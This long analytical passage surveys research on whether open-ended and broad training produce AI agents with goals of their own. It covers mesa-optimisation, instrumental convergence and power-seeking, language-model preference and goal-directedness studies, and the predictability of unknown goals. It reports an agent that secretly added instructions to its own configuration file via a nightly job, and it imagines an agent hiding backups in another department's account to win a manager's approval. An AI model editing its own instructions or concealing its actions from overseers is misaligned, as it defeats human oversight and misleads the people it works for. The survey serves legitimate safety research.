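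The paper separates three levels. The ideal objective is what the designers hope to get, the explicit incentives are what the search in fact rewards, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can themselves learn. These levels roughly match the design objective, reward function and learned goal of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the gaps between them are wider. To show how wide, Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence:

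| Level | Training an image classifier | Evolution as a search for beneficial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | A classifier that performs well | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | Higher accuracy | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | None, as a classifier isn't an agent | Hunger, sexual desire and other human drives |

Evolution produced intelligence, even though its explicit incentives have no obvious connection to intelligence. Human drives are only proxies for survival and reproduction. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

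Ecoffet and colleagues also see a possible benefit in agents outgrowing the incentives of the search that produced them. They argue that love, justice, creativity and most other things of moral worth exist because humans stopped serving evolution's incentives. Designers might therefore want the same of their agents, whereas AI safety research usually tries to tie agents closely to an objective. The analogy is risky for a designer to rely on. Humans judge the result of evolution by values that evolution helped to give them, so their approval isn't surprising. The designer of a new search would have no similar reason to expect to approve of the agents it produces.

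In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a later version of their position paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) also use the evolution analogy. They conclude that aligning an open-ended system depends on how the whole process encodes values and changes them over time, because there is no predefined reward for the system's behaviour to match.

But evolution had much less control over its products than AI developers have. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, notes that evolution could only work through random variation in the genome and couldn't control what each animal experienced. Developers choose the network, the training algorithm and the data. The essay adds that even evolution worked fairly well by its own standard, since humans are a very successful species and usually care about their children. Ecoffet and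 colleagues also mention that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so a search without a target can produce agents that people can later reshape.

In the 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo describes how indirect incentives could arise in machine learning. He considers agents that train together in a rich simulated world, where each has to keep up with the others. He predicts that their reward functions won't directly incentivise their most intelligent behaviour. For example, agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might try to outdo their rivals by working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate or forming coalitions. Researchers would care far more about these skills than about the food, but the skills are harder to recognise and reward. Ngo therefore expects researchers to reward something unimportant that makes agents compete and cooperate. He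 thinks a complex environment could have a similar effect on an agent that trains alone.

In a small example from XLand, Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of their agent at different stages of training and had every pair play each other in 1,000 worlds. In one game, the first player could score by putting either of two spheres on a certain floor, while the second wanted one of those spheres on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the first player's target, so that player's only reason to prefer one was to avoid a conflict. Later snapshots avoided conflict more often, although this didn't necessarily earn them more reward and they had never trained against each other.

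The researchers attribute the change to the shifting mix of games in training. Reward may have encouraged agents to avoid conflict in those games, though not in the game where the researchers observed this behavior. XLand's incentives were also only partly indirect. The designers wanted general ability and didn't care where the spheres ended up, but the reward on each task measured exactly the goal the agent was given.

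Neither paper concludes that agents with indirect incentives would have no goals. Ngo worries that they would acquire core motivations, such as amassing resources, that a little further training wouldn't reliably remove. The evolution case supports this worry better than it supports the idea of an agent without a fixed goal, because hunger and sexual desire are very stable even though no designer specified them.

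### Learning comes from modelling the world

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, a task nobody needs done for its own sake. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a 2020 forum essay, uses this to question whether a general AI system would have a final goal. Its title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns the universe into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. The essay, which expresses low confidence in its claims, also questions whether anyone could give a general system such a goal.

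The essay distinguishes two types of system. In the first, a single goal drives all the learning, as in AlphaGo. Training moves the program towards better play, and practically everything on the board is relevant to that. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work for making paperclips in the natural world. Dogs, for example, have almost nothing to do with paperclips, so a system that learned only from its progress in making paperclips probably wouldn't develop the concept of a dog.

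In the other type, learning improves a model of the world, and the system uses the model to solve whatever problems come up. The essay's main example is the brain. A baby learns about objects and language without a task to guide its learning. In the essay's simplified account, the neocortex builds the model, while the subcortex pushes it towards eating, drinking and sex. People usually give in to these "pressures", as the essay calls them, but can choose not to, and the pressures don't determine how the neocortex learns.

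GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is the essay's example of an artificial world-modeller. The essay argues that if its developers had wanted it always to portray humans favourably, they couldn't have specified this before training, when the model had no concept of a human. They couldn't have done so after training either, because nobody understood how its 175 billion parameters worked together. They could only have applied pressures, such as strengthening connections between "human" and positive words or filtering the output, and neither would have guaranteed the result.

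Later training methods have made part of this out of date. Developers now train a pretrained model further on examples of instructions and good responses, then with reinforcement learning, often using people's ratings of its answers. They don't need to understand the parameters, because the training algorithm adjusts them. They also don't need to define a favourable light, because they can provide examples of it. Ecoffet and colleagues mention earlier successes with reinforcement learning from models of human preferences, so the basic method predates the essay.

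The essay's point about guarantees has held up better. Further training can make a behaviour much more likely but not certain, so in that sense it is still a pressure. But the essay is wrong that guarantees are easier to get in single-goal systems because developers can simply build a constraint into the final goal. In the CoinRun experiments, researchers rewarded agents for reaching the coin, and the agents still ran past it.

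Having no set task also doesn't imply having no goal. GPT-3 learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce an error, although the essay describes world-modelling systems as doing without it. GPT-3 even had one fixed objective, predicting the next word. The important difference from AlphaGo is that GPT-3 learned to predict text it was given, so training didn't reward it for producing any outcome. Reinforcement learning after pretraining does reward models for producing outcomes, so current language-model agents are a mixture of the essay's two types.

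*AGI will have learnt utility functions* makes the related argument that nobody could write down a complex goal for a general agent, even if they wanted to build one in. In the classic picture of a goal-directed agent, a planner proposes plans, a world model predicts where each one leads, and a fixed utility function ranks the results by assigning a value to every state of the world. The essay's example is trying to write this function for an agent meant to maximise paperclips.

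The designers could define the function over what the agent observes, but they would then have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The agent would also lose value whenever it looked away from its paperclips, even to make more, and a new kind of sensor could make the function meaningless. Or the designers could define the function over the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, which would let the agent count paperclips it can't see. But they would have to know in advance how a superintelligent system represents the world, and the function could break if the agent later learned to represent it differently. Chess and Go avoid these problems because their rules specify every possible position and who has won.

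The essay concludes that a general agent will need a learned utility function $u_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is a state and $\theta$ stands for parameters learned from examples of states and their values. People could then correct what the agent values by giving it better examples, but what it values could also drift as it learns from experience.

The essay concedes that it can't prove such a function is impossible to write by hand. A bigger gap in the argument is that a learned function doesn't have to keep changing. If the developers stop training the agent, $\theta$ stays as it is, and the agent has a fixed goal, though nobody wrote it down. The essay also predicts that learned values will carry over to new situations about as well as the agent's abilities do, since both would come from the same kind of network. CoinRun, where only the agents' skills carried over, is a small-scale counterexample.

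### The agent sets its own goals

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) points out that designers can't supply reward functions in advance for tasks they can't anticipate. One solution is an autotelic agent, which generates or selects its own goals. It can choose them using intrinsic motivations, which reward things like novelty or growing competence rather than a particular outcome. No list of the agent's goals exists beforehand, but its designers still choose the motivations that produce them.

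Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tried something similar with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that had already learned to follow instructions. At the start of each run, the agent wrote itself a task. If a user had supplied one, the agent could refine or replace it. It then worked on the task by planning, running code and reading the results, and it could save notes to a file for later runs. It had access to the files around it, including its own source code. In the system prompt, its standing instructions, the researchers told it to be curious and explore.

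The agent was good at carrying out tasks but poor at choosing them. It reliably followed long, detailed instructions, but with vague ones it sometimes gave up too early or explored too little. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common. The agent sometimes set itself a task it had already done because it hadn't recorded finishing it.

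The agent's choices also depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. It looked through its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When users asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted in the next run but didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

These observations are qualitative and come from one small model that had probably never been trained to generate tasks, so they don't show what an agent trained for this purpose would do. Still, they show that letting an agent choose its own tasks need not make it hard to predict. Anyone familiar with beginners' programming exercises could have guessed much of what this one did. Nachkov and colleagues also stress that the goals an agent sets itself always stay within limits set by its design and system prompt.

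Larger models have shown more distinctive tendencies. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle it left itself a note for the next. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

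| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, o3 invented a search algorithm inspired by ant colonies, coded it and checked the code for bugs. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes.

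Three of the six models followed the same pattern in every run, so an observer who knew which model was running could often have predicted roughly what it would do. Szeider used settings that allow little or no randomness, which may explain some of this consistency, although Grok followed a different pattern each time with randomness set to zero. Szeider also ran each model only three times, and the prompt nudged the models by describing them as agents designed for exploration. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and architecture, not self-awareness.

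The results suggest that a general agent may have tendencies of its own before anyone gives it a goal. Like other findings about language models, they are only indirect evidence about open-ended training.

In both experiments, the agents made their choices under fixed instructions written by people. Such instructions limit an agent less if it can edit them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's computer. The agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

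## Can open-ended training give an agent goals of its own?

An agent without a built-in goal can still have goals, as humans do. A calculator has no goals and just does the sums people enter. Open-ended training might produce something like either. The difference matters for control because an agent with its own goals might keep working towards them whatever its instructions were.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines goals regardless of where they come from. An agent plans towards a goal if it internally represents outcomes it could influence and which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses these representations to choose actions it expects to lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which is its goal. For a goal to be the agent's own, it would also have to stay the same when the agent's instructions change. An XLand agent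 could meet the definition but not this condition, because its favoured outcomes would change whenever somebody changed its input.

### Six components of goal-directedness

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo breaks goal-directedness down into six abilities, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree:

| Component | What a highly goal-directed agent does | What lacking it could look like |
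|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model with detailed knowledge of a world that doesn't include itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible plans, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers ways to split up a question |
| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the consequences |
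| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between impulse and considered judgement |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that makes one plan and sticks to it regardless |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees.

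AlphaZero shows that an agent can be a superb planner without having the kind of goals that worry safety researchers, which is why it helps to consider the components of goal-directedness separately. Within a game, it plans, judges moves by their consequences and responds to whatever its opponent does. But its input contains nothing about itself or the world beyond the board, so it has no self-awareness and its goals have practically no scale.

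### Does training select for these abilities?

Ngo argues that intelligence doesn't automatically make agents goal-directed and that they become so only if training selects for it. He cites Moravec's paradox, that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than goals and desires, which are much more deeply ingrained in humans. He could imagine language models learning to answer questions that no human can answer without acquiring any of the six components of goal-directedness. Similarly, the human visual system is very useful without being very goal-directed.

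But open-ended training may select for goal-directedness. In a complex simulated world, agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions generally do better, so training strengthens that tendency. Competition strengthens it further, because an agent benefits from considering more plans, over a longer period, than its rivals do. Ngo cautions that the overall effect of many agents interacting is hard to predict, since among humans it produced altruism as well as scheming.

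XLand fits this description in its varied worlds and rival players, but its episodes last only about two minutes, so its agents had little to gain from thinking further ahead. Developers now train language-model agents on tasks with many steps, which moves them in the direction Ngo described. Ngo expected economic pressure to have this effect, because an AI system with a broad job is more valuable if it can work out how to do it itself.

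Even long training tasks are small compared with running a company for a decade, so large-scale goals would have to grow out of smaller ones. Ngo thinks this is likely, because an agent's goals consist of concepts, and concepts can extend to new situations. For example, people evolved to seek the approval of a small group, but some now seek it from millions. Ngo and colleagues note that the language model InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A learned tendency can therefore spread well beyond its training, but InstructGPT's tendency is to follow instructions, so the user still chooses the goal.

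Ngo also suggests, in the comments on his essay, that an AI system's goals might not extend to very strange circumstances. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if that somehow requires pursuing world peace, because the goal never covered such a case. He was unsure whether training would produce goals with or without such limits by default.

### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a more mechanical account of how varied training could produce planners. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may be like the bottle cap,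 with the training process doing all the searching. But training could also produce a network that does its own searching, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

A simple model shows why variety might favour this. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Some of this can go into rules for particular situations, and some into a general search procedure. A procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation the agent faces costs $f(x)$ bits to build. Training that gets the most optimisation into each situation would then choose

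$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

The bits used for rules have to be divided among all $N$ situations, but the agent can use the whole search procedure in every one. Suppose that training supplies 10,000 bits and that each bit of search requires 100 of them. If they all go to search, the agent gets 100 bits in every situation. If they all go to rules, it gets 1,000 bits per situation when there are ten situations, but only 10 when there are a thousand. Search is therefore worse than rules in the less varied environment but better in the more varied one.

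Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple policies, and that a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A method for solving any maze may be shorter to write down than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Training on a single maze could therefore produce a general maze-solver, so the argument also applies to narrow agents. Chess is a single task too, but its positions are so varied that AlphaZero's designers built in a search by hand.

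The paper calls its model a toy, and the model's assumptions are strong. Situations in XLand share physics and the same few relations between objects, so rules learned in one can help in another. Training also adjusts a network in small steps, so it may never arrive at a search procedure that improves performance only once most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and gave no confirmed example. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which networks without a built-in planner learned to plan, even on problems harder than those in training. It is less clear whether such networks represent an explicit objective.

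If a network does learn to search, training still tests only its behaviour, as in CoinRun, so its objective can differ from the reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to search for red objects instead. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agents search internally, though.

Even so, the agent's objective need not be fixed. In XLand, a search procedure would do much better by taking its objective from the input than by keeping a permanent one. Training in varied situations therefore favours planning, but varying the goals as well discourages the agent from becoming attached to any one of them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the range of training tasks to make learned optimisers less likely, but this could also remove the variety that keeps an agent's goal changeable.

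Objectives that help with nearly every task are the most likely to survive varied training. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to break many accidental links between reward and features of the environment, such as the one between doors and the colour red. But many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them.

### Which goals lead to power-seeking?

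The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The usual examples are surviving, acquiring resources, improving technology and keeping its current goals. These subgoals are called instrumental because the agent needn't value them for their own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has to survive long enough to fetch it.

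Ngo and colleagues report a formal version from 2021 by Turner and co-authors, who define the power of a state as its average value across many possible reward functions. In simplified notation,

$$\text{power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the most that an agent starting from state $s$ can expect to earn under reward function $R$. Turner and his co-authors prove that the best policies for random reward functions tend to lead to high-power states. For a simple case, imagine a corridor with a door at each end. One door leads to a single room and the other to a hall with three rooms. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to contain the reward, the best policy goes to the hall three times out of four, because it leaves more options open.

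Training doesn't produce goals at random, though, because developers choose the tasks and rewards, which makes some goals far more likely than others. One reader of *AGI safety from first principles* mentions Ben Garfinkel's objection that even if most possible agents with large-scale goals would behave badly, this doesn't show that developers are likely to build one that does.

The thesis also applies much more strongly to some goals than to others. Ngo argues that it leads to dangerous behaviour only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and the agent pursues power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. The coffee robot needs to survive for only a few minutes. An agent that follows rules of conduct, or whose goal is to remain subordinate to people, might never seek power. The CoinRun agents learned something like a goal of their own, running to the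 right, but money and influence would not help them achieve it.

Human history is weaker evidence than it seems, because evolution gave people a direct drive for power. That makes it hard to tell how much they pursue power because they have worked out that it is useful. Humans took over the world as many people each expanded their influence a little, without anyone following a centuries-long plan.

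### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit together. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as closely as possible:

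$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. A good fit means the model's answers come close to a single ranking.

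The fit improved with model size. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, whose answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

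Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results are good evidence of consistent answers, but much weaker evidence of goals. A well-read person can say which of two outcomes most people would prefer without doing anything to bring it about. Even in the open questions, the models only had to name a choice. Because the results are averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent rather than inconsistent. GPT-4o may also deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, which is odd if the ranking reflects a stable goal.

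The researchers also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activations, so the rankings don't come only from fitting a curve to answers. But they didn't show that these representations guide how a model acts as an agent. They found that larger models had more similar preferences and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason. If they are right, the preferences come largely from human writing and are weak evidence about the effect of training on many tasks.

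### From answers to actions

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at what models do. They measured how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal in its prompt:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random actions, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average score the model's abilities would allow. If random stacking gives a 15-centimetre tower, the model's abilities would allow 17 centimetres, and it builds one of 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weak model can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

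In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers gave it a separate task of only measuring a block. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a task that combined measuring with building two equal towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement anyway.

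Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks and in a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

This is evidence of a fairly stable trait, but one closer to diligence than to a goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal they were given. They suggest that a model may also have background goals from its training, such as finishing quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

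In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the behaviour and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grid mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a key, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

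Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The pull towards the key resembles a goal of the model's own more closely than consistent answers do, because it affected the model's actions and nobody had asked for the key. But the pull was weak, involved one kind of object in one model, and seldom kept the agent from its assigned goal.

The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest mazes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. But in preliminary tests, changing a single layer's activations at the positions the probes read had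 no effect on behaviour, so the researchers couldn't establish that these representations cause the agent's moves.

The best evidence of stable learned goals still comes from narrow agents. The CoinRun agents repeatedly ran past the coin to the end of the level, and Brown and Young's agents kept earlier preferences through further training. XLand's agents, by contrast, switched goals on demand. None of the three language-model studies tested whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal over a long period when its instructions call for something else.

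### What goals might a general agent learn?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sets out the possibilities for Agent-3, an imagined AI system in the scenario *AI 2027*. Agent-3 trains on video games, mathematics, coding and computer work, and its developers also train it to follow a written specification of how it should behave. The forecast lists six kinds of goal that could result. Three contributors to the scenario estimated how likely each was to feature prominently:

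- The written specification, even where it conflicts with what the developers meant or what training rewards (5–40%).
- The developers' intentions, even where these conflict with the specification (15–40%).
- An unintended version of either, such as an idea of honesty loose enough to allow misleading statements (40–70%).
- Reward itself, or doing whatever training would have rewarded (5–50%).
- Proxies that went along with reward in training, including generally useful things such as knowledge and resources (50–80%).
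- Something else, such as a role absorbed from science fiction or a conclusion of the agent's own moral reasoning (50–90%).

The estimates add up to more than 100% because an agent could have several of these goals. They are guesses, and the range for reward shows how much informed people can disagree.

Proxies are the possibility most closely tied to broad training. An agent that had played thousands of video games might come to value rising scores, and a score counter in an office chat program could then distract it from its work. Useful subgoals could also become goals in their own right. At first, an agent might gather resources because it works out each time that they will help with its task. Since this reasoning takes computation, training might gradually replace it with a direct drive to gather resources, even when they are useless. An agent trained on many different tasks could then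 acquire a goal that none of them set, but this is still speculation. Kokotajlo also raises the objection that the intended goals would earn high reward in training too, so the agent might learn those instead.

All three contributors think some form of "if-else" compromise is at least 80% likely, in which an agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. For example, it might do whatever earns reward unless the specification clearly forbids it. On Kokotajlo's reading, the mouse that learned to look for cheese in the corner of a maze is a simple case, because it went to the corner first and pursued the cheese only once there.

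Kokotajlo adds that an agent's goals may be stable only within a normal range of circumstances, as is arguably true of most people and current language-model agents. Outside that range, the agent might remain highly competent but pursue goals that nobody could have predicted from its earlier behaviour.

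## Does the lack of a known goal make behaviour unpredictable in principle?

Whether an agent's behaviour is unpredictable in principle depends on what the observer wants to predict. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal seems unable to predict what it will do. Some writers go further and argue that open-ended systems, or advanced AI systems in general, are unpredictable by nature.

### Four things to predict

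An observer might want to know an agent's next action, the outcome it will bring about, how often it will behave in a certain way, or what it will be able to do in future. Some of these can be easy to predict while others are hard, as with a chess engine:

| What to predict | Example | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which move will the engine play? | Hard, unless the observer has a copy of the engine |
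| Outcome | Will it beat this amateur? | Easy |
| Rate of a behaviour | In how many of its next 1,000 games will it sacrifice its queen? | Fairly easy for someone who has seen many games against similar opponents |
| Capability | How strong will it be after another month of training? | Hard to say exactly, though past progress is some guide |

The engine's moves are hard to predict because anyone who could always name the next one could play as well as the engine. Suppose a good player guesses one move in three correctly. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is $(1/3)^{40}$, or less than one in ten billion billion. Yet the same player can be almost certain that the engine will beat an amateur, because there are many ways to win and the player doesn't need to know which one the engine will play.

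An observer who knows that the engine plays to win can expect it to look for a winning line and usually find one, even in a position that has never occurred before. A record of past moves may be little help there. The expectation assumes that the engine keeps both its aim and its skill in the new position. The CoinRun agents remained skilled but did not pursue the intended aim, and KataGo seems to have misjudged the position while still playing to win.

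Someone who has watched an agent for a long time, or who knows what it trained on, can often predict its behaviour without knowing its goal. But predictable behaviour is not necessarily safe. If a very capable agent's only known goal is to make paperclips, the predicted outcome is harmful.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable" because people can't reliably determine what actions the systems will take to achieve their objectives. This is equally true of chess engines, which few people consider dangerous. His claim concerns actions, but safety depends mostly on outcomes. Aguirre also asks how people could control a superhuman general AI that they can neither understand nor predict. That depends much less on whether people can predict its actions than on whether they know its goals and whether those goals are acceptable.

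### How much uncertainty does an unknown goal add?

In practice, observers usually have a few plausible readings of an agent's goal. Information theory provides a measure of how uncertain they are. If an observer gives reading $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the entropy of the goal $G$ is

$$H(G) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

As an invented example, suppose that a company asks a language-model agent to reduce the cost of storing its data. An observer thinks the agent probably wants to save money without losing anything that people need (0.7). But it might just want the lowest possible bill (0.2), or the approval of the manager who reviews its work (0.1). The entropy is then

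$$0.7\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

If the observer knew the goal, it would be zero. How much the 1.16 bits matter depends on the situation:

| Situation | If it wants careful savings (0.7) | If it wants the lowest bill (0.2) | If it wants approval (0.1) | Uncertainty about what it will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds exact duplicates of files | Deletes them | Deletes them | Deletes them | 0 bits |
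| It finds old backups, and the manager is available | Asks first | Deletes them | Asks first | 0.72 bits |
| It finds old backups, and the manager sees only a monthly chart of the department's costs | Compresses them | Deletes them | Moves them to another department's account | 1.16 bits |

The observer can predict perfectly what the agent will do with the duplicates. An unknown goal causes uncertainty only where the possible goals would lead the agent to act differently.

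More generally, if $A$ is the agent's act,

$$H(A) \le H(G) + H(A \mid G)$$

where $H(A \mid G)$ is the average uncertainty about the act that would remain if the observer knew the goal. In the storage example, this term is zero because each goal recommends one definite act. With the chess engine, $H(G)$ is zero but $H(A \mid G)$ is large, which is why its moves are hard to predict. If $A$ stands for the result of a game against an amateur instead of a move, both terms are close to zero.

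Observers can also reduce their uncertainty by watching the agent in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions. If it asks before deleting the backups, the observer can rule out the goal of minimising the bill. The probabilities of the other two goals rise to 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. Watching the agent delete a thousand more duplicates would not change these probabilities, for the same reason that observers could not tell from 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels which goal the agents had learned.

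Entropy treats all errors alike, so the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the goal with a probability of 0.1 is the one that leads to disaster. The calculation also assumes that the agent's real goal is on the observer's list, which is harder to defend for an agent trained on millions of tasks than for a chess engine. But if a general agent reliably follows its instructions, an observer who can read them may need only a short list of possible goals.

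### The argument from the definition of open-endedness

In the conference version of their position paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument that open-ended systems are unpredictable. Their example is a system that makes one scientific discovery after another. Some discoveries may be harmless, while others may make it possible to produce dangerous biological agents, and nobody can tell at the start which will come later.

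The argument uses Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which a system is open-ended if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to an observer. As before, $\ell(t,T)$ is the loss of an observer who has watched up to time $t$ and predicts the artifact $X_T$. Let $p_t(X_T)$ be the probability that this observer gave to the artifact that in fact appeared. The derivation then has three steps:

1. By the novelty condition, for any future artifact $X_T$ there is a later one, $X_{T'}$, that the observer predicts worse on average: $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]$.
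2. By assumption, a lower loss means that the observer gave the artifact a higher probability: if $\ell(t,T) < \ell(t,T')$, then $p_t(X_T) > p_t(X_{T'})$. This holds for common measures of loss such as cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$.
3. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[p_t(X_T)] > \mathbb{E}[p_t(X_{T'})]$. There is always a later artifact to which the observer gives a lower probability on average.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is built into open-endedness and makes it hard to anticipate whether future artifacts will be safe.

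The third step doesn't quite follow, because it draws a conclusion about averages from an assumption about individual artifacts. Suppose the observer thinks four designs are equally likely to appear next. Whichever appears, the observer gave it a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 2 bits. For a later artifact, the observer gives one design a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, but each appears half the time. The average loss rises to 3.4 bits, so the later artifact is harder to predict. But the average probability also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.46, whereas the derivation implies it should fall.

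This is easy to repair by stating the conclusion in terms of average loss instead of average probability. But the conclusion is then identical to the novelty condition in the first step, so the argument shows only that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Whether any real system meets the definition, and for how long, is a separate question. Hughes and colleagues suggest testing this by measuring how well people can predict the system.

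### An observer who keeps watching

The novelty condition applies to an observer who stops learning at time $t$. Anyone who keeps watching benefits from the learnability condition, which requires that a longer history always improve the prediction of a given artifact. The definition doesn't specify which effect is stronger. Here are three invented systems that all meet both conditions:

| Loss $\ell(t,T)$ | Observer | Artifact 11 | Artifact 20 | Artifact 100 |
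|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - t/T$ | Stopped after artifact 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| | Has seen every earlier artifact | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $T - t$ | Stopped after artifact 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| | Has seen every earlier artifact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $T - t/2$ | Stopped after artifact 10 | 6 | 15 | 95 |
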